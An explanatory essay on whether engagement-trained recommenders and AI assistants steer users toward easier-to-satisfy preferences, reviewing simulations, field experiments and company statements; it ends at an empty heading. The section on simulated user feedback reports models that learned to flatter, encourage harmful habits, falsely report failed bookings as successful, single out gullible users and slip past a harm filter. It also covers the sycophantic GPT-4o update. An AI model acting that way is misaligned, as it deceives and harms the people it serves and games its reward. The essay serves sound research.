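# Whether AI assistants make their users easier to satisfy

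## The prediction about recommenders and the question about assistants

A recommender system is software that chooses which existing items, such as videos, posts or products, to show a user. Several researchers in artificial intelligence have argued that a recommender rewarded for long-run engagement will tend to shift people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, because users with those tastes engage more. The argument rests mostly on formal models and simulations. Researchers have since extended it to assistants, meaning language models that answer a user's requests in conversation, but it is much less clear which changes in an assistant's users would count as the same effect.

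Suppose a viewer with varied habits watches a Korean thriller on Monday, a nature documentary on Tuesday and an old comedy on Wednesday, and accepts her film service's top suggestion on four evenings in ten. The service also has thousands of crime series that closely resemble one another, and viewers who have settled into those accept the top suggestion on eight evenings in ten. If the service keeps suggesting crime series to her, she may grow to like them and then accept twice as many suggestions as before. This can happen without any employee planning it. A learning algorithm that tries out sequences of suggestions and repeats whichever brought the most viewing will end up suggesting crime series, provided that they really do shift her taste and that the algorithm counts viewing far enough into the future to include the gain.

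Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that content-selection algorithms on social media will learn to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable. He adds that this may be contributing to polarization in many countries. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, were more guarded in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They produced preference shifts in a simulation and noted that nobody had yet measured how much these shifts occur in practice.

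There are also ordinary reasons to doubt the prediction. Changing a person's taste is slow and uncertain, whereas showing her something she already likes works immediately, so any gain from changing her taste could be too small to distinguish from random variation. And some of what looks like a change of taste is only new information. A viewer who discovers a channel and then watches all of it has learned more about what the catalogue contains, and may want exactly what she wanted before.

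Preference drift is a change over time in what a user wants or accepts, whatever the cause. Steering is preference drift that happens because the system's objective rewards it.

### What each system chooses, and for what reward

A recommender picks from existing items. Usually, it shows the user a short list, the user chooses one item, and the system records a measure of engagement, such as a click or the minutes watched, as the reward.

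Designers then decide how far ahead the system counts rewards. Myopic optimisation maximises only the reward of the next step, while long-horizon optimisation maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. Suppose the film viewer's taste changes only after ten evenings of crime series, and that she accepts three suggestions during those evenings instead of the four she would have accepted from her usual mixture. A myopic system never starts recommending the crime series, because on each of those evenings she is more likely to accept the mixture. Over thirteen evenings, however, the crime series produce slightly more accepted suggestions on average (5.4 against 5.2), and over a hundred evenings they produce 75 against 40.

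That total doesn't show that her taste has changed, because she judges each evening's suggestion by the taste she has by then. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and, as long as the user stayed engaged, would still perform well on the standard measures.

Recommenders have traditionally optimized for the short term. Interest has been shifting to longer horizons, usually through reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards its own actions bring in. *PrefRec* (Xue, 2022) describes long-term engagement as more desirable than short-term engagement but harder to improve. A short horizon does not guarantee good behaviour, though. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as the counterexample. A misleading headline wins the next click but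 then erodes the user's trust, and that loss appears only when rewards are added up over many steps.

An assistant writes a new answer to each request, so it has no catalogue through which to steer users. Its reward is also less direct than a recommender's. In the standard training method, people compare finished answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they preferred. Developers can also train or select a system using user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, votes or continued use. Whether either method rewards changing the user depends on whose judgments count and over how long a period.

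In 2024, Carroll and colleagues applied the recommender prediction to assistants in a thought experiment about a user called Alice. To protect her health, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards her future satisfaction, the model may do best by soothing her worries until she eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied with the service. Alice might have found this outcome horrifying when she gave the instruction. The thought experiment assumes that the assistant's training counts one person's satisfaction well into the future.

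### What "easy to satisfy" can mean

A preference is easy to satisfy when satisfying it earns the system more reward for the same effort, or the same reward for less effort. This can happen in several ways, some of which apply to assistants better than others.

The simplest reason some tastes are easier to satisfy is supply. More content exists for some tastes than for others, and a fan of crime series will not run out soon. An assistant has no stock of items, but it does some jobs better than others, and a user who shifts toward those jobs becomes easier to please in much the same sense.

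Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone with a strong taste for one type of content may engage more than someone with neutral tastes. A system can also serve users more accurately when their choices are predictable than when they are half random. Russell has this predictability in mind, and the 2022 simulation built it in by making users choose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could do better by shifting users toward those tastes.

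Or the user may ask for less. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides a simple way to express this. It studies a public website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and may reject both. In its model, each voter has an acceptance threshold *r*, the quality an answer must appear to have before the voter accepts it. The voter rejects both answers when neither reaches *r*. When there is only one answer, with perceived quality *q*, the user accepts it if *q* ≥ *r*.

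A user can therefore become easier to satisfy because *r* falls. She can also become easier to satisfy because she checks answers less closely and notices fewer errors, which raises *q* even though the answer hasn't changed. If an answer has three mistakes and she catches one, she judges it as if it had only one.

Asking for less probably matters more with assistants than with recommenders. A viewer can usually tell whether she enjoyed a film, but someone who asks for a summary of a tenancy contract often cannot tell whether the summary is right, and her approval depends on how carefully she checks it.

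### Four candidates

The most literal counterpart to the recommender prediction would be users coming to expect lower-quality answers. After months of middling answers, a user would accept ones she once would have sent back. Chen and colleagues instead observed voters growing harsher toward models that had not changed.

Growing reliance means that a person hands more tasks or decisions to the assistant. Models represent reliance as the share of tasks a person delegates. An increase may reflect a change in what someone wants, but often only the means have changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the psychology of preferences and sorts them into layers: immediate wants, practical goals that people reach by interchangeable means, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A manager who stops drafting her own letters and delegates them to an assistant has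 changed her means, but she still wants good letters.

Deskilling is a decline in what a person can do without the assistant, and it includes skills she never acquires. It changes her ability and can leave her preferences unchanged. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models repeated AI use mathematically, and it accordingly uses one variable for a learner's skill and another for the share of tasks she delegates. Ability still belongs among the candidates because it can alter what a person accepts. A programmer who can no longer write a function herself compares the assistant's version with having no function at all, and she will probably miss more of its bugs. Her threshold and her scrutiny may both drop even though she wants working code as much as before.

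The remaining candidate is a preference for answers that sound certain over answers that are correct. Sounding certain may well take less effort than being right. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2024 that ordinary training on human comparisons may lead a model to win over its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The parallel with recommenders holds only if the preference for confident answers grows with use, because a preference people had all along would not be drift.

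### Three tests

The change test is whether the user changes with use. The hard part is deciding what to compare the user with. Carroll and colleagues define influence against an inaction baseline, which is how the person's evaluations would have developed if the system had done nothing. In the 2022 simulation, a recommender that showed random items stood in for having no recommender. With assistants, the nearest equivalent is an experiment that randomly assigns similar people to use the assistant or do something else, and the choice of that other activity matters a good deal.

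Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to text with either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for such a conversation in future, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. But before the conversations, 69.6% of participants in one experiment and 63.2% in the other had already chosen AI. Preferences therefore changed rather little among people who talked to the AI, and most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human and then moved toward humans.

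A change in a user makes them easier to satisfy only if the system now gets the same reward for less effort, or more reward for the same effort. The voters in the study by Chen and colleagues don't meet this test, because they became harsher over time and a pickier user takes more effort to please. Researchers could test for such a change directly by showing people the same flawed answers before and after some months of use, and counting how many they accept and how many errors they catch.

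The reward test is whether the change happens because the system's objective rewards it, and it separates steering from every other kind of drift. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues use, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it changes how the user's evaluations develop, compared with inaction. This is a property of the objective alone. A real system may be unable to act on the incentive, and users may also drift under a system that has none. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing two versions of a system that differ only in what training rewarded, to see whether the drift differs too. Without that comparison, one can at least check whether developers trained on a signal that the drift would increase.

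None of these tests settles whether a change is bad. With a teaching assistant, changing the user may be most of the point.

A finding can easily pass the change test and fail the other two. Suppose a bookkeeper uses an assistant for tax questions. Huang and Vishnoi put skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the expected loss on a task to be the squared shortfall from 1. In their model the share of tasks she delegates, *p*, changes at the rate

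*dp/dt* = *κ p*(1 − *p*) [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θₐ*)²],

where *θ* is her own skill, *θₐ* is the assistant's, and *κ* sets how quickly she adjusts. If her skill is 0.6 and the assistant's is 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.16 − 0.25. That is negative, so she delegates less and less. Then the developer releases a version with a skill of 0.8. The bracket becomes 0.16 − 0.04, and her reliance climbs.

With use, she sends the assistant more questions because delegating works better. Her standards stay the same, since the model scores all work against a fixed target and each question needs as good an answer as before. The equation also has no term for the developer's reward, so a tool that never learned from anyone's feedback would have had the same effect on her.

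In a companion equation in the same model, the bookkeeper's own skill decays as she stops practising. Once she has forgotten her tax law, she may no longer recognise the answers she used to reject, so the cost test needs to be applied again.

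## Why a long-horizon recommender steers users toward cheaper tastes

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates the case for steering. A recommender earns a reward of 0.5 per step by serving a user's current taste, A, and would earn 1.0 per step if she had taste B. Moving her from A to B takes three steps of showing her content she doesn't yet care for, during which the recommender earns only 0.2 per step.

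| Steps counted | Total from staying with A | Total from moving her to B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

A recommender that plans four steps ahead earns more by leaving her alone. With five steps, it earns 0.1 more by moving her, and each further step adds 0.5 to that difference. If A earns *a* per step, B earns *b*, and the move takes *m* steps that earn *c* each, steering earns more once the horizon is longer than *m*(*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *a*) steps, which is 4.8 here.

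Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards gradually instead of ignoring everything after a fixed step. It multiplies the reward *t* steps ahead by *γᵗ*, where the discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. If the user stays indefinitely, steering yields more total discounted reward when 0.2 + 0.8*γ*³ is greater than 0.5, which requires a *γ* above about 0.72. A myopic recommender has a *γ* of 0, so it never starts steering.

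This assumes that B earns more, that three steps are enough to shift her taste to B, and that her taste then stays there. If she gets bored with B, or cancels her subscription during the three dull steps, staying with A could be better at any horizon.

### How the simulated users choose and change

A 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues puts a learning algorithm in this position without specifying which taste is easier to satisfy. Each user has a preference vector *u*, a list of numbers for how much she likes each feature of content, and each item has a matching vector *x*. Her engagement with an item is the dot product *u*·*x*, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. In the experiments, the vectors have two entries and a length of 1, so tastes and items are both directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. A user with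 a taste at 130 degrees has an engagement of 1 with an item at 130 degrees, 0.5 with an item at 190, and −1 with an item at 310.

At each step the recommender shows her a slate, meaning a selection of items. It can choose among six mixtures, each centred on a different direction. She then picks an item according to a logit rule, a standard formula from economics for choices that are partly random:

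probability of picking *x* ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × exp(*β* *u*·*x*).

The number *β* sets how consistently she picks what suits her. If half the slate matches her taste exactly and the other half is 60 degrees off, she picks a matching item 62% of the time when *β* is 1 and 88% of the time when *β* is 4. Her average engagement rises from 0.81 to 0.94 with the same slate.

After choosing, the user may change her taste. Carroll and colleagues adapted this part from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), an economic theory in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview thinks about what she would do if she held it, then judges the result partly by her current worldview, with weight *λ*, and partly by the new one, with weight 1 − *λ*. This can push people to extremes even without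 a recommender. Bernheim and colleagues prove in their appendix that, in one problem where worldviews lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the best choice is always an end of the scale. Which end is best depends on whether the person starts above or below a threshold.

In the simulation *λ* is 0.9, so users care mostly about their present taste but lean slightly toward more "convenient" tastes, meaning tastes with which they would expect to enjoy the feed more. They base this expectation on what they have just seen. Carroll and colleagues assume that users overestimate whatever is most common, and model this by cubing each item's share of the slate. If half a slate is crime, a quarter documentaries and a quarter comedy, the user expects future feeds to be 80% crime. A recommender that fills the slate with one kind of content therefore makes it convenient for users to like that kind.

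### Two regions of predictable users

The simulation spreads content evenly around the circle, so no taste has a larger supply than another, and some tastes are easier to satisfy only because they are more predictable. Carroll and colleagues gave *β* a local peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees, and started the users near 130 degrees. The lower peak is about 50 degrees from there, and the higher one is about 140 degrees away, most of the way to the opposite side of the circle.

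They trained two policies (rules for choosing slates) with the same algorithm, changing only the discount factor, which was 0 for the myopic policy and 0.99 for the long-horizon policy. They also scored "penalised" versions of both. The table gives totals per simulated user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Policy | Engagement at the time | Same choices judged by initial tastes | Same choices judged by tastes under a random recommender |
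|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by gathering users around the far peak. The second column of results scores the items users picked by the tastes they had at the start. By that standard, the long-horizon policy's total is about zero, so users with their original tastes would have got nothing out of the whole run.

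The myopic policy shifted people's tastes in the same direction, though much less. Its objective did not reward such shifts, but showing people what they will click on now can still change what they like later.

### The random recommender and the penalty

Judging recommenders by users' initial tastes is harsh, since tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have compared their users with people who knew all the available content and could develop their preferences freely. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the random recommender stands in for them. Users who get it stay fairly spread out but drift toward the nearer peak, away from where the long-horizon policy takes them. The long-horizon policy therefore scores even worse against these users' tastes (−1.09) than against initial tastes.

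A random feed is a questionable baseline for how tastes would develop naturally, because hardly anyone chooses films at random. Without a recommender, people would rely on friends, reviews and habit. A random feed does have the advantage that it isn't optimized for any goal.

The penalised policies maximise an equally weighted sum of three terms: engagement at the time, the value of the same choices judged by users' initial tastes, and their value judged by the tastes users would have had under the random recommender. This worked well for the long-horizon policy, whose score by initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the plain myopic policy achieved.

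A real platform can observe slates and choices, but not tastes. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to infer tastes from simulated histories of slates and choices, and used its estimates to train new policies. The penalised long-horizon policy then scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 by initial tastes, which is nearly as good as before. The estimates were less reliable as a measure of harm. The network estimated the original unpenalised long-horizon policy's value by initial tastes at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the policies correctly, but its estimate made the steering look milder than it was. The network was also given the correct choice rule, which nobody knows exactly for real people, though a moderately wrong rule did not hurt the predictions much.

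### What the researchers put in

Steering benefits the recommender in this simulation mostly because of assumptions that Carroll and colleagues built in. They made the simulated users more predictable with some tastes than with others, and had them move toward convenient tastes. Users also have to pick something from every slate, so the recommender can't lose them by showing dull slates. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentives, and that not all real settings are like this.

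In the simulation, an ordinary learning algorithm rewarded only for engagement learned by itself to move users past the convenient nearby taste to a distant one that produced more engagement. The two unpenalised policies differed only in their discount factor, so the extra shift must come from the horizon. The reward test requires this comparison, though here it was made on simulated users.

Other simulations have the same structure. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), the designer explicitly rewards the recommender for shifting users' political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation happens now, or even that current systems are capable of it. He took the idea from Evans and Kasirzadeh, who had found that a simple learning algorithm would polarise simulated users without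 being instructed to. They assumed that seeing opposing views made users more polarised, and this assumption at least has some support from an earlier study of real social media users. But the algorithm could exploit this effect only because the researchers had built it into the simulation.

### A model in which no taste is cheaper

It is useful to know what happens without the cheap regions. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, also treat tastes and items as vectors of length 1, with enjoyment equal to their dot product. Their users follow a simpler rule. After seeing item *q*, a user with taste *p* moves to

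*p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*,

rescaled to length 1, where *η* sets how impressionable she is. She moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes, in proportion to how strongly she feels.

If the recommender shows her the same item forever, and she likes it even slightly at first, her taste converges to that item. The proof gives the exact speed:

1/(*pₜ*·*q*)² − 1 = (1 + *η*)⁻²ᵗ × [1/(*p₀*·*q*)² − 1].

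If her initial liking is 0.2 and *η* is 0.5, her liking rises to 0.84 after five showings and to more than 0.99 after ten. Her total shortfall from perfect enjoyment therefore never exceeds a fixed amount, however long she stays. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising enjoyment is nearly trivial in this model, because a recommender only has to find something she doesn't dislike and keep showing it.

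A recommender can also make users' tastes less varied without steering them toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. Here, every taste yields the same reward once the user holds it, so the recommender has no reason to favour a particular one. If the catalogue contains an item that fits her taste exactly, the recommender can get the maximum reward without changing her taste. But if it doesn't, and the recommender always shows each person the nearest available item, each person's taste moves to match one of the items in the catalogue. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. For example, a thousand listeners with slightly different tastes in jazz might end up with about five tastes between them because the service has only five jazz playlists.

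They also show how a recommender could avoid this. Suppose nothing in the catalogue matches a user's taste exactly, but there is one item 30 degrees to each side of it. Showing her only one item draws her to it, but choosing between them at random pulls her both ways, so she settles near where she started. This works only if she becomes less impressionable over time and the recommender knows or can work out her initial taste. It also requires suitable items, because with items 60 degrees to each side, the same formula implies that the strongest average pull is at a right angle to her original taste.

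Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that the rule leaves out boredom. They cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and a user who tires of an item would not converge to it. Recommendations can change tastes in both models, but the models differ on whether a longer horizon makes this worse, because their designers made different assumptions about people.

### What field experiments have found

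Long-horizon recommenders already exist. By 2022, according to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube, Meta and others had led work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, with significant gains in performance. It is much harder to find out whether any of these systems steer people, because a company's records show what users did, not what they would have wanted otherwise.

The best evidence that a real feed changes people comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and moved their political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to regard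 the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, but their party allegiance did not detectably change.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views, according to Nature Asia (2026). Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. Some of the persistence may therefore come from those accounts, which keep supplying the same material, rather than from people's tastes.

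These results pass the change test, at least for opinions. They don't show that users became easier to satisfy, since a feed that ranks posts better would raise engagement even if nobody changed. The experiment compared an algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't show whether the reward test is passed.

The asymmetry may also explain why some earlier research found no effect. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* describes a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 American election, which turned off Facebook's algorithm and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Turning off an algorithm is a poor way to detect its effects if they persist afterwards. In another experiment, which Kanwal and Tran cite, people gave up Facebook altogether before the 2018 election. They became less polarised and reported greater well-being, but they also lost their friends'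 posts and the news, so the experiment doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

Even a lasting rise in engagement can come from a change in the recommender rather than in the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform temporarily promoted content meant to serve a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence indicates that this was largely because the recommender had learned from users' responses to the promoted videos and changed what it showed them. The campaign may have revealed interests that users already had.

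Even a very large experiment can fail to show whether a recommender changes users' tastes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025, in which a control group kept the older recommender. The new versions contained routine improvements, mainly ways to extract more precise signals from existing data. The experiment can measure how better recommendations change what people play. To detect a change in taste, Netflix would also have to give both groups the same recommendations afterwards and see whether they still chose differently.

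None of these experiments was designed to vary how many steps ahead a recommender counts its rewards, so the central claim from the simulations, that a longer horizon produces more steering, remains untested on real users. There is decent support for the weaker claim that feeds can change people.

### Limiting the shift

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed discourages a system from changing users, but the system will still do so if the gain is large enough. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed a cap, which they call bounded influence. At each step, they measure the distance between the user's expected preferences and those she would have developed under a baseline policy. Each distance must stay below a limit *δ*, and the sum of the distances over the whole period must stay within a budget *B*.

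Tastes A and B illustrate the difference. Suppose B is at a distance of 1 from A, and the user covers a third of that distance on each of the three steps. Her distances from A at each step add up to 9 over ten steps. A penalty of 0.3 per unit of distance lowers the total for steering her from 7.6 to 4.9, just below the 5.0 for leaving her alone. Over twenty steps, however, the total for steering is 11.9 after the penalty, compared with 10 for leaving her alone, so the system steers her. A cap of *δ* = 0.5 rules out the move however long the horizon is.

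Kanwal and Tran intend *δ* to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline at each moment, so it would forbid a slow change over ten years as firmly as a sudden one. Because the budget adds up the distance at every step, a small but permanent change will eventually use up any budget, while a large but brief one may not.

They leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. Where preferences can't be observed, they suggest comparing how people act in a fixed situation, which is close to what the Netflix experiment would need. The baseline is the hardest to choose. They say it might be a human tutor for a teaching system. If someone's existing preferences are tied to addiction, a rule that keeps a system's effects close to what would have happened anyway would preserve the addiction too.

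## Whether assistants are rewarded for changing their users

In the recommender simulation, steering users increased the reward because training counted rewards far enough ahead to include those received after the user had changed. Assistant developers, however, train on several signals at once and then choose between finished versions. Only some of these signals and choices reward changing the user.

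### Three ways a changed user could pay off

A developer could train a model on the sum of its rewards over many turns or sessions with the same user. An answer in March would then get credit for the user's satisfaction in June. This would directly reward lasting changes in the user, but it is hard to do. The developer needs records that link one user's sessions, and a way to identify which of several hundred answers affected later satisfaction. The records are becoming easier to get. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities for a user. However, an agent can serve someone for a year without being trained on rewards summed over a year.

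Developers can instead train on single ratings. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-up, training makes similar answers more likely. No answer gets credit for how she rates the next one, so training doesn't reward changing her permanently. It rewards discovering what she already likes, such as answers that sound certain. An answer can also earn a better rating by swaying her as she reads it, but the effect only has to last until she clicks. She may still change as a side effect, as the myopic recommender's users did, and next year's model will then learn from the ratings of changed people, even though training didn't reward the change.

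A company can also test several versions and keep whichever retains more users. Suppose version A keeps 90% of its users each month. Version B keeps 88% in the first month, but those who stay come to depend on it, and it keeps 95% of them each month after that. A one-month test favours A, but B leads by 83.6% to 81% after two months and by 68% to 53% after six. A company that tests for two months will therefore release B, even if nobody designed B to make people dependent or knows that it does.

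Choosing the version that retains the most users can therefore reward a lasting change in those users, if the test runs long enough. This method is much less precise than training, because a company can only choose among the few versions it has built. Retention figures are also easy to misread. If B annoyed its casual users into leaving in the first month, the remaining users would be those who had liked it from the start, and the figures would look the same as if B had changed its users.

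### An experiment with simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models that were small by 2024 standards on simulated user feedback. Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
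|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs, and wants approval | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
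| Political-questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

A second language model played the user in place of human participants and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers scored each answer by averaging the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They counted the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

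The original model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from her workplace, and the trained model praised the plan and told her how to avoid notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became harmful with training.

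At first, a model could get high ratings from every simulated user by harmful means. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would probably reward difficult advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement of their bad habits, and others who did not. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, which might describe the user as gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' bad habits and give everyone else appropriate advice.

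The assistant could identify gameable users without a profile that mentioned gullibility. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to tell them apart by that preference, and did so faster than it had with the original profiles. When half the users were gameable and both kinds had identical openings, it could only tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

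The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the harm very little, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

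Existing benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to tell people what they want to hear) would have missed much of this, because the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

### Whether the simulated users changed

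The simulated users' preferences did not change. The therapy and political conversations lasted one turn, the other two kinds lasted two, and no opening appeared twice, so no simulated user could return later with lower standards. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because it exploits flaws in how users reward answers. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing what people value.

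The action-advice conversations are the closest to an exception. The assistant's first answer could lead a simulated user to try the harmful activity, and users who tried it had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Because the score averaged both turns, training did reward changing what the user did. But the change was in the user's circumstances within one conversation, and the researchers call the setup unrealistic.

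The researchers also tried counting rewards over as many as ten steps, a modest version of long-horizon training. This did not significantly increase harm compared with counting one or two steps. The result is weak evidence that a longer horizon is harmless, because training was unstable and the researchers concluded that their method did not optimize well enough. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

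The study therefore gives good reason to worry about training on ratings, but almost no reason to think that such training makes users easier to satisfy over time.

### Feedback from real users

A similar problem appeared in a real product within six months of the study. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

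This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. If the assessment is right, the update exploited people's existing liking for agreement. The ratings presumably came from people using earlier versions, so they can't reflect any change that the new version caused.

OpenAI also chose between versions when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' preference. In tests of this kind, OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A short test of what people like can favour a flattering model whether or not it changes them.

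*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed account of training on real reactions. Meta's assistant lets users put a heart on an answer. Researchers at the company trained a model to predict which answers would get hearts, used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

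| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to end conversations by saying goodbye because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A system rewarded for long-run engagement would be unlikely to learn to end conversations early, so this looks like ordinary exploitation of a single rating.

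Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. A new user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their first-day answers with hearts was 10 percentage points higher. But only about 0.1% of answers get a heart. A 28% increase brings that to 0.128%, and if the same relationship held and were causal, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%. Training on hearts therefore puts very little pressure on a model to retain users.

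That could change. Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as future targets for optimisation, though they say very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This is a sensible remedy for flattery, since someone who acts on bad advice may later regret having liked it. But it also introduces an incentive to change users, which single ratings lack, since a person may be satisfied after six months only because she has come to expect less.

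### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI has since rejected time spent as a goal. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time or clicks, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which the company treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI made a firmer pledge in January 2026, when it announced plans to test advertisements. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

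Time spent and return visits are different measures. Someone who has stopped writing her own emails may open ChatGPT ten times a day for a minute each time. A company could keep its promise about time spent and still choose the version that made her dependent, because that version would score well on daily return visits. OpenAI has not said that it trains models on return visits, and tracking them is very different from training on them. But if return visits influence which version OpenAI keeps, it is already selecting for retention.

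Outside observers have mostly doubted whether the pledge will last. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged OpenAI's promise about time spent harder to keep than its other advertising promises. Communicate reported that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about the company's commercial incentives. Samantha Jacobson, OpenAI's head of monetization partnerships, says the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* notes that earlier platforms made similar promises, and expects the pledge to be tested when OpenAI's $2.5 billion advertising target gets harder to reach.

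In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, a 2026 interview, ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry says the service grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months and that the company is staying "very focused" on how fast it grows. But a company can grow by attracting new people without making existing users easier to please.

OpenAI's published usage figures don't settle much either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. We can't tell what effect the reminder had without knowing how many similar conversations end that quickly anyway.

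### What weakens the incentive

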